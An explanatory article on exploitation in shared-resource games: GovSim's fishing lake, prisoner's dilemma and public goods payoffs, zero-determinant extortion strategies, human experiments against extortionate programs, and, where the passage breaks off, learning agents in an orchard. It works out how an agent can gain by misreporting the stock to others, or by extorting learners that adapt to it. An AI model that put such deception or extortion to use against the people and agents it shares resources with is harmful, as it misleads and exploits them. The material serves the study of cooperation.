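# Exploitation in shared-resource games: how agents take advantage of cooperators, what it does to cooperation, and whether contracts or reputation limit it

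## Shared resources, cooperative norms and what counts as exploitation

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on. Whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others, and the stock regrows only if enough of it remains. Fisheries, groundwater basins, pastures and forests are the standard examples. Game theorists treat them as social dilemmas, in which each user does better by taking more, but all do better if everyone holds back. More recently, computer scientists have put artificial agents into the same dilemmas to see whether they can sustain a shared stock. They first used programs that learn by trial and error, and then the language models behind chatbots.

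Agents who limit their harvest keep a shared resource productive for everyone, including those who don't. An agent exploits cooperators when their cooperation lets it gain at their expense. How much it can gain, and for how long, depends on how the resource regrows and how the cooperators respond.

### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim, which includes a fishing scenario. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to that limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. If the fishers take a total of 50 tons from a full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so each fisher can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons a year.

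Suppose one fisher takes 30 tons a month and the other four keep to 10 each. They catch 70 tons in the first month, and the remaining 30 double to 60. If the other four each land their usual 10 in the second month, the exploiter gets the last 20 and the lake is empty. The exploiter's total is then 50 tons, compared with 120 if all five had kept to 10 a month for a year. Landing a full 30 tons in the second month before the others started fishing would raise that total to only 60.

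Smaller excesses delay the collapse but lead to much the same outcome. If one fisher takes 15 tons a month instead of 10, the monthly total rises to 55. The lake then starts successive months with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the fishers empty it in the fourth.

If the other four instead cut their catches to 5 tons each, the total returns to 50 and the lake's fish stock lasts. The exploiter then takes 360 tons a year, while each of the others takes 60.

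| Monthly catches | Exploiter's year | Each other fisher's year | The lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 120 | 120 | Lasts |
| One takes 30, four take 10 | 50 | 20 | Empty in month two |
| One takes 30, four take 5 | 360 | 60 | Lasts |

On this lake, then, a fisher gains from long-run exploitation only if the others hold back. They have a reason to do so, because when one fisher refuses to cut back, each of the other four gets 60 tons by holding back and only 20 otherwise. The philosopher Bovens, whose classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* follows, regards dilemmas of this shape as a many-player version of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A player in such a dilemma does better by holding back when few others do, and by taking more when most others hold back.

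But making room for the exploiter works only if all four cut their catches immediately. If three cut to 5 tons and the fourth stays at 10, the total catch is 55 and the lake is fished out in the fourth month. Waiting also fails, because after one month at 70 tons the lake holds only 60. The group can then take at most 30 without shrinking it further, and the exploiter alone takes that much. The four would have to stop fishing altogether to keep the lake at 60.

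Committing to 30 tons is a gamble for the exploiter. It brings 360 if the others yield immediately and 50 if they never yield, compared with a safe 120. If those are the only two possibilities, committing is better on average once the chance that they yield exceeds about 23 per cent. Manipulation matters because an agent that can raise that chance does far better than one that merely takes more. Manipulation is exploitation that works by changing what other agents believe, learn or are rewarded for.

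The one exception comes at the end of the game. A fisher who knows that the twelfth month is the last can take 10 tons a month for eleven months and then the 60 tons the others leave, for a total of 170, without anyone else having to catch less.

### Three smaller games

Much of the theory uses games without a stock, because they isolate the temptation. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs (the row player's first) it looks like this:

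| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating. Exploitation occurs when one player defects and the other cooperates, which gives the defector 5 and the cooperator 0. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

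The donation game is a special case in which each player decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. Both gain from a swap, but each would gain more by receiving a cap and keeping their own. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so defecting saves 1 whether or not the other player cooperates. With the payoffs in the table above, a player has a stronger incentive to defect against a cooperator, which gains 2, than against a defector, which gains only 1.

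The public goods game extends this to a group. Each player may pay into a common pot; the pot grows by some factor and the players split it equally, whether they paid or not. In the three-player version of Tewolde and colleagues the payoffs are those of players who start with one unit each and whose contributions grow by half:

| Players who contribute | A contributor gets | A non-contributor gets |
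|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | (none) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | (none) | 1 |

A player who contributes a unit gets only half a unit back, so withholding it always leaves that player better off. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or contributions without holding back or contributing oneself. The six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defect when they play such dilemmas once, with no further arrangement between the players.

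### Equilibrium, and the threat that sustains cooperation

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and it can depend on a threat that no one should believe. For example, a fisher might vow to poison the lake if anyone takes more than 10 tons. If the others believe the threat and stay at 10, nobody gains by changing strategy, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. But if somebody took 11 tons, carrying out the threat would destroy the fisher's own living.

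Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating at any point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows those strategies. The economist Rasmusen defines it as strategies that remain a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every stretch of play from some point onward.

Repetition makes a believable threat available. Let two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round let there be a probability δ that another follows. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy; the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses it alongside tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's previous move. Two grim players expect

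3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, both are worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14, while at δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and betrayal 5.33. The comparison is the same in every round, so waiting to betray offers no advantage. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. The payoffs in Tewolde and colleagues' donation game give the same threshold.

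The result holds only if the players don't know which round will be last. If they do know, they defect in that round because they can't be punished afterward. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The fisher who strips the lake in the twelfth and final month is acting on the first step of this reasoning.

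Repeated play also protects against exploiters less than it seems to. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however likely the next round is, and so do many lopsided arrangements. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other repeats a cycle of cooperating twice and then defecting. The first averages 2 a round and the second about 3.67. If the chance of continuing is high enough, the first player does better by accepting this than by retaliating forever at 1 a round, and the threat of permanent defection can sustain the arrangement. Economists call the general result the folk theorem. Extortion strategies, which fix the user's gain at a multiple of the co-player's, operate in this same range of outcomes between fair cooperation and mutual defection.

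### Ruin, and the communities that avoid it

In his famous paper *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) imagined herdsmen sharing an open pasture. Each herdsman keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" and proposed coercion agreed to by the majority of those affected. In a later text on the website of the Garrett Hardin Society, he conceded that, to judge from his critics, his most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

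*Cooperative behavior in a spatial model of "commons"* (Ali, 2018) expresses the herdsman's incentive as a formula. An agent that uses the resource at rate x earns x(2 − X/N), where X is the total use by all N agents. With five agents at rate 1, each earns 1. If one doubles its rate, it earns 1.6 and the others earn 0.8 each. If all of them double, everyone earns nothing. When each of the five acts only in its own interest, they reach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 5/3, where each earns about 0.56. This equilibrium income approaches zero as the number of agents grows. Unlike the lake, the model has no stock that shrinks from month to month, so a lone exploiter can keep earning 1.6 even if the others don't cut back.

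The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities often avoid the ruin Hardin predicted. She and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources. Many of the users had made their own rules about who could use the resource, how much each could take and who kept watch, with penalties that started low and rose with repeated breaches. The researchers found no community that relied on the grim strategy. Ostrom acknowledged that users sometimes fail. In her laboratory experiments, anonymous players who could not talk to one another overharvested badly, and just letting them talk helped a great deal.

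Such communities have a cooperative norm, a shared expectation about how much each agent may take or must give. Most members follow it, and the group responds when someone breaks it. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a later encyclopedia article by Hardin, gives the example of stinting on old English pastures, where custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. It also suggests that the response can be quite mild in a small group. In the colonies of the Hutterites, a religious community that holds its goods in common, shame is enough to manage the sharing up to about 150 people. Above that, members begin to give less and ask for more. Such a norm protects the lake, but a would-be exploiter can also use it to predict how much the others will leave in the water.

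### Exploitation, mistake and panic

A collapsed resource is poor evidence of exploitation, because people also overuse resources that they alone control. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 participants, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone and with exclusive rights to it. They still built up 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed, on average, and ran the stock down to 15 per cent below its best level, probably because they misjudged the delayed effect of fishing on the stock. Language models make similar errors. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures in GovSim to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their own catches on the group.

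Groups often fail to sustain a shared resource, so the cause matters. In *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons*, 31 groups of Chinese and Spanish participants harvested a virtual forest for profit, and only two groups settled on the largest sustainable harvest. About half had passed the point of no recovery or were on their way to it. These totals alone do not show how many participants were taking advantage of others in their group.

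Panic differs from exploitation but often follows it. In the Econlib article, Hardin describes how a commons is spoiled in two stages. First, one user gains by ignoring the limits that others respect. Then some of the others see that they are losing out and rush to get their share before their competitors do. On the lake, a fisher who takes 30 tons in the second month because the stock has just dropped to 60 may only be trying to get a share before the fish are gone.

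A fisher who takes too much may be mistaken, panicking or exploiting the others, and the catch looks the same in all three cases. A mistaken fisher takes less after learning how the stock regrows, and a panicking one takes less when firmly assured that the others will hold back. An exploiter sees that assurance as a chance to take more. Experimenters can vary both the information and the assurance, so controlled studies are far better evidence of exploitation than records of who took what.

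Exploitation requires a loss to the cooperators, so not every free rider is an exploiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Philip Pettit's distinction between free riders, who enjoy a benefit that others provide, and "foul dealers", who benefit by hurting others. Somebody who skips a vaccination when enough neighbours have had theirs may do those neighbours no harm, whereas a job applicant who lies takes a chance away from the honest ones. When a lake is already being fished at its limit, every extra ton caught harms the other fishers.

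### Four routes

The simplest way to exploit the other agents is to take more of the shared resource. This requires no skill and no contact with them. If the stock can collapse, the exploitation tends to end quickly, for the reasons given in the lake example.

A second route is to shape the others' incentives so that yielding becomes their best reply. The fisher who visibly commits to 30 tons does this crudely, by leaving the other four to choose between 60 tons a year and 20. A subtler exploiter rewards each small concession and punishes each attempt to resist. An agent that simply adjusts towards whatever gives it the best results will then end up with the smaller share.

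An agent can gain the same extra share without a confrontation by misinforming the others. Suppose four fishers rely on the fifth for the monthly count, and the fifth reports 70 tons when the lake holds 100. A lake of 70 tons can sustain a catch of at most 35, so the four limit themselves to 7 tons each, believing that all five are cutting back because of a poor season. The fifth can then take 22 tons while keeping the total catch at 50, which doesn't shrink the actual stock. Over a year, the fifth takes 264 tons and each of the others takes 84.

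The last way to exploit cooperators is to abuse the rules that protect the resource. If the group suspends anyone caught overfishing, a false accusation can remove a competitor. An accuser who takes over the suspended fisher's quota can then catch 20 tons instead of 10 without endangering the lake. Contracts and reputation, the two limits on exploitation that researchers have examined most closely, are both open to this kind of abuse. A contract is a binding agreement that moves payoff between agents according to what they do, and its terms can favour whoever drafted it. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it, and it is only as reliable as the agents who pass it on.

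## Extortion in repeated games

Repeated play can support lopsided arrangements. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force such an arrangement on another with a simple rule, which most game theorists had assumed was impossible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can adopt a fixed rule that fixes the relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. With an extortion strategy, the player's gain over mutual defection is always a fixed multiple, above one, of the co-player's gain.

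### Fixing the ratio of gains

These rules are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the player using it cooperated, after only the opponent cooperated, and after both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and unconditional defection is (0, 0, 0, 0).

A co-player with a longer memory has no advantage in such a match. Press and Dyson proved that for any longer-memory co-player, there is a memory-one co-player against whom a memory-one player would get exactly the same score. This is because the memory-one player reacts only to the last round, so the co-player's longer memory affects the score only through how often it cooperates after each possible last-round outcome.

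Press and Dyson derived their result by writing the long-run payoffs as a ratio of determinants. One column of the determinant depends on one player's strategy alone, and that player can choose it to make the determinant zero. The whole class is therefore called zero-determinant strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a more elementary proof by tracking only the probability that the extortioner cooperates.

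Over a long game, the changes in this probability from one round to the next must average out at zero, because a probability that kept rising or falling would leave the range from 0 to 1. But the change after each outcome depends only on the extortioner's own rule. An extortioner who has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 11/13, for instance, has lowered its cooperation by 2/13. Suppose it picks its four probabilities so that every change is proportional to

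(own payoff − 1) − χ × (co-player's payoff − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. Since the changes average zero, this expression must average zero too. In the long run, therefore,

own average − 1 = χ × (co-player's average − 1).

The co-player's strategy determines how often each outcome occurs, and so how large the two gains are, but it cannot change their ratio.

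The table below shows the calculation for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 3. Each row lists the extortioner's move first. The last column is the change plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, and the change alone if it has just defected.

| Last round | Own payoff − 1 | Co-player's payoff − 1 | Own − 3 × co-player's | Divided by 26 | Chance of cooperating next |
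|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor from 13 upwards, including the 26 used here, gives valid probabilities and the same ratio of gains. A larger divisor only makes the extortioner slower to switch between cooperation and defection. The resulting rule looks harmless because it usually returns cooperation for cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, but it never cooperates after both players have defected.

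The ratio becomes exact only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. With this rule, the expected payoffs after N rounds miss it by at most 26/N, which is 0.26 points after 100 rounds and 0.026 after 1,000. The proof also requires the same payoffs in every round, so it does not directly apply to a lake whose stock shrinks when fishers take too much.

Besides extorting, a player can use this kind of control to fix the co-player's average payoff at any chosen value between 1 and 3, with what game theorists call an equalizer strategy. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could switch slowly between equalizers to reward some arbitrary feature of the co-player's last thousand moves, and so manipulate how the co-player develops. No player can fix its own average payoff in the same way, so an extortioner needs the victim's help.

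### Giving in and holding out

Suppose that the victim of the factor-3 rule always cooperates. Only two outcomes then occur, and the extortioner's long-run rate of cooperation, x, must satisfy

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x),

which gives x = 7/11. The extortioner earns 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, or about 3.73 on average. The victim earns 3 in seven rounds and nothing in four, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3.

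A victim who cooperates less does worse, as the two other rows of this table show.

| How often the victim cooperates | How often the extortioner does | Extortioner earns | Victim earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Half the time, at random | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never | Never, in the long run | 1 | 1 |

No pattern of play earns the victim more than full cooperation. Any increase in the victim's average payoff raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Full cooperation gives the extortioner 3.73 and the victim 1.91, the highest averages the game's payoffs allow under this constraint.

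An extortioner can therefore exploit a naive learner, meaning an agent that improves its own payoff while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Cooperating raises the learner's payoff, so it moves towards cooperating all the time. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In ten runs, which differed in how easily the learner could adjust each of its four probabilities, it always ended at full cooperation, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this must always happen, but a much larger number of trials gave the same result. Some learning programs have since rediscovered extortion on their own.

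An extortioner's payoff is limited even if the victim always cooperates. As the extortion factor rises without bound, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, while the victim's falls towards 1. The victim could also get 1 by always defecting, so in the limit it has no reason to cooperate.

A victim can defend itself by refusing to adapt to the extortioner. If it drops from full cooperation to half, it loses 0.39 a round and the extortioner loses 1.17. Committing to tit-for-tat reduces the extortioner's payoff further. In a long match, tit-for-tat equalises the two players' payoffs, while the extortioner's rule makes its gain three times the victim's. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1, when the extortioner could have had 3 by cooperating. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) reports a more general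 result from earlier work, that an extortioner facing a fixed, "unbending" opponent does best by lowering its extortion factor to 1, which is a fair split.

Holding out against an extortioner can work only if the extortioner will notice. Press and Dyson compare the game to an ultimatum, in which one player proposes an unequal division and the other can accept it or leave both with little. A victim who understands this can refuse in the hope of a better offer. But if the extortioner has fixed its rule and, in their words, "gone to lunch", refusing only costs the victim money. The fisher who commits to 30 tons a month puts the others in the same position.

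Once the victim always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 a round by always defecting, which is more than the 3.73 it earns through extortion. But this would remove the reward that keeps the victim cooperating. The extortioner must therefore keep to its strategy despite both the short-term gain from defecting and the victim's protests.

### Why extortioners fail in populations

An extortion strategy that does well will spread by imitation or inheritance, and its users will then meet one another more often. When two factor-3 extortioners play each other, each one's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. In a population of only extortioners, each player therefore earns 1 a round, the same as in a population of defectors.

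Cooperators can therefore spread among factor-3 extortioners, because a newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91 against each extortioner, while extortioners earn 1 against each other. With random matching, both types average about 2.52 when four in nine players are extortioners. This mixture is also unstable, because a newcomer who always defects would average 3.22 in it.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) showed that a strategy can outscore a rival strategy in every match and still die out. They tested an equalizer that holds any co-player to an average payoff of 2. Its rival was win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. The equalizer wins their match by about 2.45 to 2, but two equalizers earn only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift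 players cooperate and earn 3 each. In replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, the equalizer went extinct whatever its initial share of the population. Simulations with 1,024 individual agents gave the same result.

Adami and Hintze also found that players who can recognise one another can displace unconditional defectors if they cooperate among themselves, use the equalizer only on strangers, and make up more than a fifth of the population. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, since outsiders can evolve to imitate the insiders' recognition sign or to defect against anyone who carries it.

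Extortion can still help a population move from defection to cooperation. In the evolutionary simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, a population of defectors can keep defecting for a long time. Extortioners and defectors earn the same against each other, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance. Once defectors are rare, the strategy win-stay, lose-shift takes over, and the population cooperates. Extortioners persist only in very small populations, of at most about ten players for the payoffs in the model, because earning more than one's co-players matters more there than earning a high payoff.

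Extortion may give way to its mirror image, generosity. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, whose baseline is the payoff from mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection. If the pair falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 each, a generous player with a factor of 3 accepts a shortfall three times as large as the co-player's. One such strategy cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 2/11 after cooperating alone, 1 after defecting alone and 4/11 after mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector, it earns only about 0.69 while the defector earns 2.23. The defector exploits it, but would earn 3 by cooperating.

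Stewart and Plotkin proved that, under weak selection and in any population of more than two, selection favours replacing an extortioner with a suitably generous player. A generous strategy resists replacement by every other strategy only if it is moderately generous. In a large population, its user's shortfall can be at most about twice the co-player's, so a factor of 3 is too generous. Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of 100 that could adopt any memory-one strategy, with successful strategies more likely to be copied. The populations spent over 100 times longer near the moderately generous strategies than expected by chance. These results apply to players who copy whoever earns most, and they depend on everyone meeting everyone else.

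A computer tournament without evolution produced much the same result. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, matched 204 strategies against one another in matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times. Three standard extortion strategies won 85 to 87 per cent of their matches but finished 200th, 201st and 202nd by total score, at about 1.8 points a round. In roughly two thirds of their rounds, both players defected. The strategy with the highest total score averaged 2.94 points a round and won only 23 per cent of its matches.

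Yet the best performers still behaved like extortioners towards weak strategies, while cooperating with other strong ones. These strategies had evolved under selection for total score, and most used more than one round of memory. This is compatible with Press and Dyson's theorem, which concerns a single match against a fixed memory-one player. In a mixed field, a longer memory helps a player identify its opponent. Selective extortion is harder for a community to eliminate than unconditional extortion, because its users cooperate with one another.

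Extortion can also last if exploiters and victims belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them. Extortioners then never meet each other, however common they become. They might still switch to outright defection once their victims cooperate fully, but slow adaptation prevents this. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and symbionts that play the repeated game and reproduce according to their payoffs. When the two evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later settled on extortion strategies and the symbionts on cooperation. The hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage of slower evolution the Red King effect.

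### People against extortionate programs

People don't adapt the way symbionts do. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or whether the opponent was human. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. Each student faced one of four programs: strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, mildly generous or strongly generous. The strongly extortionate program used a factor of 3, like the worked example, but changed its behaviour as fast as the mathematics allows. Its four cooperation probabilities were 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0.

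All four programs gave the students a financial reason to cooperate in every round. The students cooperated 67.7 per cent of the time with the generous programs and 34.2 per cent of the time with the extortionate ones. The gap widened between the first ten rounds and the last ten, as cooperation rose from 53 to 76 per cent with the generous programs and from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent with the extortionate ones. The smaller increase could easily be due to chance. By the end, a third of the students facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous ones.

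Both extortionate programs beat their human opponents, as the theory requires. But they earned less than the generous programs, which lost to theirs:

| Program | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 cents |

The strongly extortionate program would have made about 37 cents a round against a student who always cooperated. Resisting also cost the students money. Excluding the 10 euros they received for turning up, they made about 13 cents a round against the strongly extortionate program and 28 against the strongly generous one.

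Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. A student who cooperated 10 per cent less with the strong extortioner reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents a round and their own by 1.1 cents. The ratio of these losses, 2.6, is close to the 3 that the program's rule implies in a very long game, and is within the usual range for experiments in which people pay to fine one another. More than half the participants said afterwards that a wish for equal outcomes had affected their decisions.

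But the same behaviour could come from habit or confusion. Students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the co-player had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. Anyone who copies the co-player's last move will cooperate less with a program that defects more, even without judging it unfair. The extortionate programs also opened with a defection, while the generous ones opened with cooperation. Sixty rounds may be too few for people to learn that cooperating with a partly random opponent increases their payoff. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet the students learned to cooperate with them.

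Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested some of these explanations with 256 students. They used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs again, but varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students didn't know, generosity earned more at both lengths, so extra time to learn was not enough to give extortion the advantage. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, and extortion earned more over 500.

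With both changes together, the result reversed. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, on the usual scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Students cooperated at similar rates with both, 68 per cent with the extortionate program and 65 per cent with the generous one, but the extortionate program kept more of the resulting points. Students' cooperation with it rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred.

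People seem to accept an unequal bargain from a machine that they would refuse from someone they believe is a person. The fairness explanation fits this result better than simple confusion does, although Wang and colleagues point out that the habit of returning defections may stop people from discovering which choices earn the most. Even under the most favourable conditions, the program averaged only 2.94, well short of the theoretical 3.73 and slightly below what steady mutual cooperation would have earned. Its average rose clearly above 3 only in the last 60 rounds, when it reached 3.13.

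In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) analysed data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment and found that purely selfish learning cannot explain how people behave when earning more means accepting an unfair result. Their simulations, which suggest why a concern for fairness might survive, compared a selfish learner with one that tries to reduce the gap between the two players' payoffs when the gap is large and raise their total when the gap is small. In a donation game where helping costs 1 and brings the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs. Replacing one of them with the fairness-minded learner led most pairs to cooperate. As with hosts and symbionts, the advantage depends on timing. Selection favours the selfish learner if players change their way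 of learning about as often as their strategies, but no longer reliably favours it if they change their way of learning more slowly.

A preset program is an ideal extortioner because neither pity nor temptation can sway it. People are less reliable. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) finds that people do try to extort one another, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just cause cooperation to break down. This matches the theory, in which a victim's full cooperation gives the extortioner a reason to go further and defect.

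A reward from outside the game can make extortion more profitable than generosity. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners earned more than their co-players but less from the game than generous players in a comparison group. Their total was higher than the generous players' only because of a 10-euro bonus. Their co-players often defected, at their own expense, to discipline them, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

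The power to replace a co-player supports extortion more directly. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 participants could replace their co-players, and 13 of them behaved as extortioners. These 13 cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, while their co-players cooperated in 59 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their co-players 16.1. When participants with the same power did not extort, they and their co-players each earned 22.1 cents. Refusing to give in is a weak defence when the extortioner can replace the victim with someone more compliant.

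### Extortion in larger groups

A shared resource usually has more than two users, and a single player's influence shrinks as the group grows. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the theory to repeated games with any number of players. In a group, an extortioner fixes the ratio between its own gain and the average gain of the others. In a public goods game where the pot grows r-fold, the largest extortion factor that one of n players can enforce is

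χ = (n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n),

as long as the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, there is no upper limit.

This ceiling equals the ratio of a free-rider's gain to a contributor's gain when all the other players contribute. With five players and contributions multiplied by 1.5, four contributions of one unit make a pot of 6, and everyone receives 1.2. Each contributor gains 0.2 after subtracting the unit they put in, while the free-rider gains the full 1.2, so no extortion strategy can enforce a ratio above six. As the group grows, everyone receives more from the pot, but a free-rider still saves only one unit, so the ceiling falls.

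| Players | Highest factor if contributions grow by half | Highest factor if contributions double |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No limit | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 3.86 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.06 | 2.02 |

Larger groups therefore limit extortion but don't eliminate it. If contributions are multiplied by 1.5, a single extortioner among a hundred players can still gain about three times as much as the others do on average. The limit is tighter when contributions are more productive, as the last column shows. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also finds that extortion becomes harder as players join, though it compares the extortioner's gain with the sum of the others' gains rather than their average.

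Extortioners can recover some of the lost power by acting together. Hilbe and colleagues define an alliance as a set of players who agree on the same zero-determinant strategy. In a group of 20, if eight allies each use a rule that would give a lone user an extortion factor of 1.25, together they enforce a factor of about 1.46 on the outsiders. Larger alliances can enforce larger factors, and there is no upper limit once the allies make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group. This threshold is a third of the players if contributions are multiplied by r = 1.5, half if r = 2 and three quarters if r = 4. When an alliance of this size contributes nothing, outsiders who contribute break even at best.

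How far an alliance can extort others also depends on the kind of dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to bear a cost for everyone in the group to receive a benefit larger than that cost. Even a large alliance cannot extort without limit in this game, because a single outsider who volunteers secures the benefit for every outsider and still has a net gain.

The fixed ratio holds whatever the outsiders do, even if they form their own alliance. Together, the outsiders do best by cooperating in every round. But the extortioners' rule fixes only the outsiders' average payoff, so each outsider may prefer to let the others cooperate. An extortioner in a group therefore cannot count on compliance as it could with one naive learner. The four fishers who face an exploiter on the lake have the same free-rider problem.

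People sometimes choose extortioners to act for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, subgroups elected representatives to play a collective-risk dilemma, in which the whole community must reach a contribution target or risk a loss. Voters favoured representatives who pursued their own subgroup's success and behaved like extortioners, contributing less than others while giving the other subgroups reason to make up the difference. This exploits the other subgroups to benefit the representative's own, which gives voters a reason to re-elect the extortioner.

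## Reinforcement learners that discover exploitation

Press and Dyson derived extortion mathematically, and the programs that extorted students followed preset rules. A reinforcement learner has no such rules. It starts by acting more or less at random and becomes more likely to repeat actions that increase its numerical reward. If taking advantage of other agents increases that reward, the learner can learn to do so by trial and error, without anyone having asked for it.

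### Twelve learners in an orchard

In an early demonstration, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) placed twelve learners in a simulated orchard where the only reward comes from picking apples. At each time step, an empty spot may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

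| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | For ever |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Once the agents have picked a patch bare, it stays bare until the simulation resets after 1,000 steps. The orchard can die one patch at a time, unlike the lake, which collapses all at once.

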